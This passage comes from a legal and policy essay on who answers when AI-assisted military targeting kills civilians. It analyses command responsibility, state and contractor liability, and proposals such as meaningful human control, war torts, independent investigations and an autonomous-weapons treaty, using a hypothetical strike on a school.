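The International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because he was far from his troops. He had sent them into the Central African Republic in 2002, where they murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 the trial judges found that he had known about the crimes and done too little, and sentenced him to 18 years. The appeals chamber acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is for a remote commander to investigate troops in a foreign country, and held that a commander need not take every conceivable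 measure.

A commander with live video and digital logs knows far more than Yamashita did and can stop a strike from another continent, so distance should be a weaker excuse today. But the soldiers in both cases knew whom they were killing, so neither case is a precedent for punishing a commander whose staff believed a false file.

Armies can discipline commanders more easily than courts can convict them. According to The Cove, published Australian doctrine has no specific standard for a commander who has 90 seconds to approve an AI recommendation. The Cove suggests relying on command responsibility under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I. Article 86 covers subordinates' breaches of the laws of war as well as their crimes, and mentions both disciplinary and criminal responsibility. An army could therefore use it to discipline a commander who had good reason to know that staff were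 skipping checks.

### States and the missing court

Attributing a strike to a state is much easier than attributing it to a person. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains that under international law, whatever a state's own armed forces do is the state's conduct, no matter who or what carried out the individual act. The paper is about cyber weapons, but the rule is general. It removes the problem of many hands, because nobody has to work out which office or program made the mistake. A state that acts through someone else's militia is harder to hold responsible. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that even financing the rebels, equipping them and selecting their targets was not enough to make the United States responsible for what the rebels did.

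The state must also have broken a rule, though the violation usually need not be intentional. Under American policy, a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful satisfies the duty to attack only military targets. But Just Security treats the duty to verify targets as separate, so relying on a years-old record of a fixed building can break the law even if the belief was sincere. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has ratified, makes a state liable to pay compensation for such violations "if the case demands".

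Victims can seldom enforce a state's responsibility in court. The ICC tries only individuals. The ICJ hears disputes only between states, and only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012, in a case between Germany and Italy, the ICJ ruled that a country's courts may not hear claims against a foreign state over what that state's armed forces did on the country's territory during a war. That leaves victims with only the courts of the country that carried out the strike.

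American courts once held officers personally liable for damages. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) cites an 1804 case in which a Captain Little had seized a Danish ship on the orders of the secretary of the Navy. The orders exceeded what Congress had authorized, so Little owed the owner damages, although he had acted with "pure intention". Since 1988, a federal law has generally required people to sue the United States itself, not its employees, for the employees' negligence. But the United States hasn't consented to suits over combat in wartime, or to most suits over harm that occurs abroad.

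The combat exception barred a suit by the families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), Judge Stephen Reinhardt of the Ninth Circuit held that the exception applied even though Congress had never declared war on Iran, and regardless of whether the Navy had acted "carefully or negligently". He rejected the government's argument that courts are unfit to judge military decisions at all, so the obstacle to such suits is a statute that Congress could change.

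A state can still choose to pay. Another judge in the case noted that the United States had paid the passengers' estates but had made a point of not admitting wrongdoing. Iran had also sued at the ICJ, and in 1996 the United States settled for $61.8 million for the Iranian victims, again without admitting liability. Families whose own government is weak, or friendly with the attacker, may have nobody to bring such a case.

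### Contractors that build to order

A company doesn't share the government's immunity, so victims may do better to sue whoever made the weapon or its software. The law on such suits comes largely from a 1983 helicopter crash off Virginia. David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards and so was useless under water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000 from the manufacturer.

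In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the majority held that a maker of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the United States about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that manufacturers who had to pay for the government's design choices would refuse the work or raise their prices. It added that the defence would not cover a stock helicopter that an official ordered by model number, since the government would have had no particular interest in how the hatch opened. When the defence does apply, an official's approval of the design protects the company and immunity protects the government, so the victim may have nobody to sue.

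In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court limited this defence. A Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company, had built a suicide vest inside Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, partly with tools he didn't need for his job. The blast killed five people and disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army mainly blamed Fluor's lax supervision. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit against Fluor because it arose from combat activities, but the Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three. It held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only for doing what the government told it to do, and Fluor had allegedly ignored the government's instructions.

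Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, which can't be a defendant. If South Carolina law applied, Fluor might also have to pay for the military's share of the harm. Alito expected both sides to demand sensitive documents, which the government might be able to withhold only by claiming the state-secrets privilege, as it did after the Waycross crash.

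Foreign victims of a strike have a harder case than an American soldier. The families in *Koohi* also sued the makers of Aegis, alleging that design defects had led the crew to mistake the airliner for a fighter. The Ninth Circuit dismissed that claim too. It reasoned that no one, including the companies that supply the weapons, owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom a military directs authorized force in wartime. The majority in *Hencely* did not mention *Koohi*, so it is unclear how much of this reasoning survives. After *Hencely*, a court could treat the Navy's decision to fire at the airliner separately from a confusing display, which might be the maker's own fault.

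Foreigners have lost another way to sue. In 2008, former detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq sued CACI, a company that had supplied interrogators there. Their surviving claims, for conspiracy to commit torture and other cruel treatment, relied on the Alien Tort Statute. This 1789 law lets foreigners bring some claims under international law in American courts. In 2024 a jury awarded three men $14 million each, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*.

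The verdict stood for less than six more months. In June the Supreme Court decided in *Cisco v. Doe* that judges may not create new kinds of claim under the statute. It left open only claims for three offences that eighteenth-century English law recognized: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. On 28 August the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The judges did not find that the jury had been wrong about what CACI did. A family whose child died in a mistaken strike would now have to sue the software's maker under ordinary negligence law, perhaps that of the country where the strike took place.

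### Who judges lawful use

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a report that Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the military should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but it does not let Google veto lawful operational decisions.

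OpenAI had also accepted "all lawful use", along with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic rejected the phrase because it thought existing law had loopholes. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of its models in military contracts. According to The Cove, a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March, but an appeals court in Washington denied it an emergency stay in April.

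Under terms like Google's, the government decides in practice whether a use is lawful. Because the networks are secret, a company may never learn which strikes its model contributed to. A promise of lawful use does little to prevent mistakes, since officers who bomb a school they believe is a barracks think they are acting lawfully. Limits on autonomous weapons don't apply if a human approved the target.

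The agreements could help or hurt the companies in court. A company without a veto can argue that the strike was entirely the military's decision. But a general-purpose model that the company also sells to the public resembles the stock helicopter in *Boyle*, because the military didn't specify how it should summarize a target record. The comparison is weaker if the company adapted the model to military requirements.

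### Five signatures and a school

Suppose the United States is fighting a war abroad. A database lists a building as a barracks, but it became a school four years ago. Software puts it on a list of 300 recommended targets, with a summary that leaves out the date of the record. An analyst certifies that the building is a barracks, a second officer validates the target, and a specialist predicts no civilian deaths. A lawyer advises that the strike is lawful, and a commander approves it. The missile kills sixty children. None of the five people who signed knew that the building was a school. A recent satellite photograph was available, but nobody opened it.

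| | War crime | Command responsibility | Dereliction of duty | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | No, because there was no intent | No, not a commander | Possible, if in uniform | Families can't sue the analyst personally |
| Lawyer | No, because there was no intent | No, not a commander | Possible, but harder to prove | Families can't sue the lawyer personally |
| Commander | No, because there was no intent | No, because no subordinate committed a crime | Possible | Families can't sue the commander personally |
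| Software maker | No, the ICC can't try companies | No | No | Doubtful after *Boyle* and *Koohi* |
| State | No, the ICC can't try states | No | No | Probably owed, but no court can order it |

The strength of a case against the analyst depends on the office's rules. If they required a photograph from the last 90 days, a charge of dereliction would be fairly strong. If they allowed analysts to accept old records, the charge would be weak, and whoever wrote the rules would be more to blame. Much the same applies to the officer who validated the target. A charge against the lawyer or the harm specialist would be weaker because they worked from the analyst's description. The case against the lawyer would be stronger if the file had shown the record's date and the lawyer had said nothing.

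The commander's guilt can depend on what the analyst knew. If the analyst had recognized the school and certified it as a barracks anyway, the analyst would be a war criminal, and a commander who should have noticed could be guilty under Article 28. If the analyst was only careless, a commander who knew and did the same things is not guilty of any war crime.

New information could also change the commander's position. If a drone showed children running from the building and the commander then ordered a second missile, the second strike would be hard to call a mistake. Just Security raises a similar question about Minab, where investigators would need to establish whether anyone saw the result of the first missile before releasing the others.

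The software maker's liability depends largely on who decided to leave out the date. If the military had asked for shorter summaries, approved a precise design without dates and received a warning about the danger, *Boyle* would probably protect the company. If the company's engineers left out the date to save space, *Boyle* would not protect it, but it could still argue under *Koohi* that it owed the children no duty of care. The families would also need evidence from classified logs to show that the summary had affected the outcome.

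The case against the state is the strongest. Its forces fired the missile, and opening the photograph was feasible, so it probably owes compensation. The families can ask their government to negotiate for them or hope for a voluntary payment. If no recent photograph had existed and the staff had taken every other feasible precaution, the state might have broken no rule and owed nothing.

### Sparing mistakes or rewarding ignorance

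This result may mean that the law is working as intended. War crimes are among the gravest offences, and Heller would reserve them for people who knew what they were doing. Reinhardt gave similar reasons in *Koohi* for barring civil claims. He reasoned that Congress didn't want troops to be overly cautious in combat, when boldness might be necessary. He also thought that war harms so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only the victims of negligence, and that few Americans would want to punish service members for defending their own lives.

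These reasons suit the captain of the Vincennes, who had to decide quickly during a battle, but are less convincing for an office analyst who had days to open a photograph. Reinhardt's point about the number of victims could also support compensating all of them instead of none.

On the other reading, the law rewards people for not knowing. Bo suggests that people may use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole system. In the five-signature case, an analyst who opens the photograph, sees a playground and signs anyway risks a war crimes charge in some courts, while one who leaves it closed risks dereliction at most. *Boyle* can have a similar effect on a software maker. The company must warn the government of dangers it knows about, so if it never tests its product on old records, it has less to disclose.

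Courts can limit this advantage. Many treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowing it, but a prosecutor then has to prove that the person suspected it. Dereliction charges don't require that proof, so Filler can fairly argue that when an army leaves careless officers unpunished, it has often chosen to. His argument doesn't apply to compensation for the families, because stricter enforcement won't help them if no court can hear their claim.

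Even the decision to prosecute may not be independent. In the American system, commanders decide whether to bring most dereliction charges. In the five-signature case, that commander could be a senior officer who had demanded the 300 targets.

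## Proposals for assigning responsibility

Under existing law, the people who approved the strike in the five-signature case risk at most a charge of dereliction, and the families can't take their claim to court. Some proposals from philosophers, lawyers, legislators and diplomats would change how people approve strikes, so that someone notices the school before the strike. Others would require someone to explain the deaths afterwards or pay compensation for them.

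### Meaningful human control

The British group Article 36 popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and campaigners have demanded such control ever since. The International Committee of the Red Cross repeated the demand in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But even an officer who clicks "approve" without looking has some control, so the phrase needs a test for when control is meaningful.

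In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, which apply to a whole system, including both its machines and the people who use them:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A targeting process that would treat a building the same way whether it held soldiers or pupils fails this condition.
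- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, among its designers and users, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a human to approve each attack. A well-understood weapon that engages targets far from its operator could meet both conditions, and a fighter pilot who shoots at icons on a screen might not meet either.

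The five-signature case fails the tracking condition despite its five human approvals. The building had been a school for four years, but that fact would not have changed anything in the process. The case may also fail the tracing condition. The commander may not have known that the software's summaries left out dates, and the engineers who designed the summaries may not have expected anyone to bomb a building based on one.

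Designers can build some of this control into the software. For example, it can hide its label and confidence score until the analyst has recorded what the building is. If the analyst's answer differs from the label, a colleague looks for new evidence. This would not have protected the school, because the analyst and the software relied on the same old record. A cruder measure, having the software block every fixed target until someone had opened a photograph from the last 90 days, would have worked better.

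If looking at a recent photograph takes 20 minutes, checking all 300 targets on the list takes 100 hours, or about a day's work for 13 analysts. Armies may object that they don't have the time, but this is a small amount of work for planned strikes on buildings. The objection does hold for a missile that is a minute away.

A harder objection is that an army can meet the conditions on paper by giving commanders a short course and certifying that they understand the system. Defenders of the theory can reply that both conditions are testable. In an exercise, an army could plant files on buildings that have changed use and count how many strikes the process stops. It could also ask commanders what the software leaves out. If they don't know, the blame moves to whoever put the system into service without making sure that someone understood it. But the theory includes no rule for who should run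 these tests or what should happen to people who fail them.

### A named official

Joint Service Publication 936, which the British Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, requires each part of the ministry to have a senior officer for responsible AI, so outsiders know whom to ask. This addresses the problem of many hands, because the officer cannot say that the matter belonged to another office. But someone who oversees a whole organization's AI may know little about any one program, so a stricter version would name an official for each system.

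The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argued in 2022 that people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon could accept moral responsibility in advance for its effects, including those nobody foresaw. They can do so because they know when they go ahead that nobody can predict everything the weapon will do. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a moral gambit. An officer who made it would have known the risk and agreed to take the blame, which answers Sparrow's complaint that blaming an officer for a machine's choice is unfair.

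Taddeo and Blanchard require that responsibility fall on individuals, not on the organization. The people who accept it must be able to understand the system and judge how predictable it is, and there must be audits and a procedure for finding and correcting mistakes. Taddeo and Blanchard also limit the argument to non-lethal uses, so it doesn't cover a missile strike. Anyone extending it to lethal uses would have to explain why an officer's consent makes it acceptable to risk other people's lives.

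If a colonel had signed for the targeting software in the five-signature case, the colonel would be responsible for the missing dates despite never having heard of the school. That might seem harsh, but it would have given the colonel a strong reason to ask, before the war, what the summaries left out. The colonel's signature wouldn't cover the out-of-date database, which somebody would have had to sign for separately.

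A philosopher's reply in 2023 objected that military incentives would prevent the scheme from working. Accepting responsibility means little if nothing happens to the person who accepts it, as was the case after the Kabul drone strike of 2021. Commanders may not want to pursue cases that call their own judgment into question, soldiers gain little by reporting each other, and voters and legislators rarely know enough to demand action. The colonel might feel guilty and outsiders might blame the colonel, but the army would carry on as before.

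The same reply raises the opposite worry that, if an army enforced the scheme, officers would be too cautious about approving software. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration argue that the public blames the agency for approving a dangerous drug, but seldom for deaths that a good drug could have prevented while it waited for approval, which gives the agency a reason to be too slow. A colonel who could lose a career over one bad strike, and who would get no credit for bad strikes that the software prevented, might likewise reject software that protects civilians.

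A moderate penalty would reduce both problems. Navies already relieve captains of command after collisions, so armed forces can enforce this kind of responsibility when they want to. They might not want to when the dead are foreign civilians rather than their own sailors.

### The American defence bills for 2027

Congress could make some of these duties law. Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced a bill on military AI on 8 June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, included most of the bill in its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, according to Arms Control Today. The draft would require AI systems to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

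That phrase adds little by itself. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully already rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". The draft would also forbid the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it borrows that standard from Directive 3000.09 and, as NOTUS points out, doesn't explain what the standard involves.

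The provisions on records and reporting are more useful. Systems would have to record the data and logic they used to select targets, and operators would need a way to intervene or stop them. The Pentagon would have to set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, report incidents involving autonomous weapons, and give Congress details of its safety testing. This would ease Deeks's worry that legislators may not know which incidents to investigate.

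In the five-signature case, the record of the target's selection should show what data put the school on the list. But the strike might never enter the repository. The software accurately summarized a false record, so the Pentagon could say that no system had failed. The missile was also not an autonomous weapon, since a human had approved the target. Reports of near misses might help more. If analysts had earlier caught and reported three schools listed as barracks, someone reading the entries together could have seen that the database was unreliable.

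Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy on AI may be out of date six months later. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a duty to record why a building is on a target list stays relevant when the software improves. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, thinks Congress could make a difference by legislating the human role in decisions to use force.

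At the end of 2026, it was still uncertain whether any of these proposals would become law. The House passed its version of the act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared that version with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, and no final act was publicly known by early December. The Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

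Enforcement would also need money. The Senate committee assigned testing of these systems to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The funds come from a separate appropriations bill. The Senate's version, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft on 15 November.

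### War torts

In 2016 Crootof proposed "war torts" to close the law's loophole for accidents involving autonomous weapons, and in 2022 she widened the idea to armed conflict in general. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim money, such as a factory's pollution of a neighbour's well. Under her proposal, states would pay for the harm their attacks do to civilians, whether or not the attacks were lawful.

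To get compensation, the families in the five-signature case would have to show whose missile hit the school and whom it killed. The problem of many hands would no longer prevent them from being compensated, because they wouldn't need to prove that the analyst had been careless, see a classified log, or know whether the army had used software.

Claimants would still need somewhere to bring their claims, such as an international commission. The United Nations commission created after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 showed that such a body can handle very large numbers of cases. It awarded about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants, paid mostly from Iraq's oil revenue. But Iraq had lost the war, and the Security Council had condemned its invasion. A victorious power would face no such pressure to pay for a lawful strike.

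Critics could also say that a rich state would treat the payments as the price of bombing. Whether it did would depend on the amount. Suppose one of the 300 targets is a school, the strike kills sixty children, and the state pays $1 million for each death. The total is $60 million, or $200,000 per target, which is far more than it costs to have an analyst check a photograph of each one. At $5,000 for each death, closer to the voluntary payments that American forces often made in Afghanistan, the total is $300,000, or $1,000 per target, and an army might save little or nothing by checking.

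Even a large payment may not change how targeting staff work if it comes from a general fund they never think about. Taking the payment from the budget of the command that carried out the strike would give that command a direct reason to keep its records current.

States might accept war torts more readily than one would first expect, because they could pay without admitting a crime, just as the United States paid for the victims of Flight 655 without admitting liability. Some families would see this as a defect, because they want to know who was to blame as well as to receive money.

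### Investigations on the aviation model

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates airliner crashes in the United States. It is independent of the airlines and of the agency that regulates them, and it publishes its findings. Under international aviation rules, the only purpose of such an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. American law also bars the use of the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, so people can speak to the investigators more freely.

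Armed forces usually investigate their own strikes. After the attack on its hospital in Kunduz, Médecins Sans Frontières asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a permanent body created under Additional Protocol I, to investigate. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, and neither gave it. Congress could create a board, modeled on aviation accident investigators, that would not need consent. The board would have staff with security clearances, the power to demand records, and a deadline that the secretary of defense could not extend. Under a 30-day deadline, the Pentagon would have had to give the public a first account of the Minab strike by 30 March 2026.

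In the five-signature case, the board would interview everyone who signed and the engineers who designed the summaries. It would probably report that the database was four years out of date, that the software left out the date and that nobody opened the photograph. It would recommend showing the date of every record. Nobody would lose a job because of the report itself, but the families would learn why their children had died, and other officers using the same software would be warned.

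The comparison with aviation is imperfect. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators all want to know why a plane crashed, because frightened passengers stop flying. An army has less to lose when it kills foreigners, and it controls most of the evidence. Independent investigators may also be unable to visit the site during a war. But much of the evidence about a mistaken target is in the army's own files, which a board with legal powers could obtain. Deciding what the board could publish would be harder. Officials who want to hide a mistake would probably argue that disclosing the date of a photograph, or the reasoning of the people who saw it, would reveal how a sensor works, though it rarely does.

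### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Supporters of a treaty want common rules for all armed forces, because existing humanitarian law has few rules specific to autonomous weapons. Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the United Nations expert group, told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint that some governments think such rules would also close gaps in accountability.

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked that expert group to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported the idea or were open to it. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia objected, JURIST reports. Izumi Nakamitsu,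 the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 version of the experts' draft, has a full section on accountability. It states that people and governments remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states must make individuals accountable by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control", and should provide training and understandable controls. They must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war, and to take appropriate action.

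Because the draft says "internal," armies would investigate themselves, as many American units did in Iraq and Syria. It also does not provide for compensation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, told the experts in March that real accountability is possible only if humans have meaningful control over the weapons.

The experts revised the text before they adopted it on 4 September. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the final version includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute and important paragraphs were gone. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the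 text didn't reflect all the progress of the talks, but considered it enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

Governments also read the agreed words differently. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards, according to another United Nations transcript. A commander accused of ignoring the text could cite statements like these.

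The draft would do little to assign responsibility for the harm to the school, because it is about weapons that choose their own targets. The adopted text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In the five-signature case, a commander approved the target, so the missile falls outside that description.

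Some decision-support software might still be covered. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that the text refers to weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated with the weapon. Under the looser wording, a program that analyses sensor data could count as part of an autonomous weapon because the weapon may use its output. Countries bound by Article 36 might then have to give the program a weapons review. The program in the five-signature case could be covered when it sends targets to a drone that attacks by itself, but not when it sends the same targets to a commander. Sari says it isn't clear whether governments intended such a broad meaning.

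The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that earlier drafts had limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The deleted limit dealt with a mistake very like the one at the school, since other objects can stop being military targets before the weapon arrives. A civilian bus, for example, might carry troops one week and passengers the next. The ICRC wants the limit put back, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also urges governments to keep a paragraph requiring these weapons to be traceable and explainable, which would help investigators even if a treaty created no new court.

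Critics often object that a treaty won't matter if the countries with the most advanced weapons stay out. Supporters often respond by citing the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined, but for long periods it followed many of the rules, and the mines became much harder to defend in public. The example became less encouraging in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

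### Who would answer for the school

The table applies each proposal to the five-signature case as if it were already in force.

| Proposal | Who would answer | To whom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Whoever put the software and its procedures into service | Not specified | The army should redesign or withdraw the system; no set penalty |
| Named official | The colonel who signed for the software | Superiors, and in Britain ultimately ministers | Loss of the post, if superiors enforce it |
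| Senate committee's draft | The Pentagon, if the strike counts as an incident | Congress | Hearings or new restrictions; no new penalty for individuals |
| War torts | The state | An international claims commission | Compensation for the families |
| Independent investigation | All five signers and the software's designers, who must explain what they did | The board, and the public through its report | Published findings and recommendations, but no punishment |
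| Treaty, on the 2026 text | Probably nobody new, because a human approved the target | Nobody new | None |

Of these proposals, only war torts would reliably get money to the families. The named official is the only person who would face a penalty without proof of carelessness, and the investigation is the proposal most likely to establish what happened.

### Where the proposals conflict

The sharpest conflict is between blaming people and getting them to report candidly. An analyst who expects to be charged with dereliction has good reason not to tell a safety board that nobody opened the photograph. A colonel who would lose a post over the software's mistakes has similar reason to keep near misses out of the repository that the Senate committee wants.

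The US Air Force has a partial solution for aircraft accidents. After a serious crash, it can hold two separate investigations, one that looks for the cause and promises witnesses confidentiality, and another that produces a report the public and the courts can use. A similar split could work for strikes, because public investigators could tell from a log that nobody had opened the photograph, even if no one confessed. The confidential interviews would be most useful for learning why nobody opened it. The staff might, for example, have had 300 targets to get through by morning. That explanation would also be the most likely to embarrass a senior officer, so an army might keep it in the confidential report. Congress could require the public report to include any deadlines and target quotas.

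The named official's penalty could depend on whether they reported earlier problems. A colonel who reported three near misses and asked for better data might keep the post after a later accident, while one who hid them would lose it. The same rule would have to apply to superiors, so if the colonel's general ignored the reports, the general should answer for the accident rather than the colonel.

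War torts fit well with confidential safety investigations. Since the families wouldn't have to prove fault, they wouldn't need the witnesses' statements, and the army would save no money by keeping those statements vague. But compensation can also make it harder to assign blame, because a government that has paid the families can say it has done its duty and may see little reason to ask who ignored the photograph.
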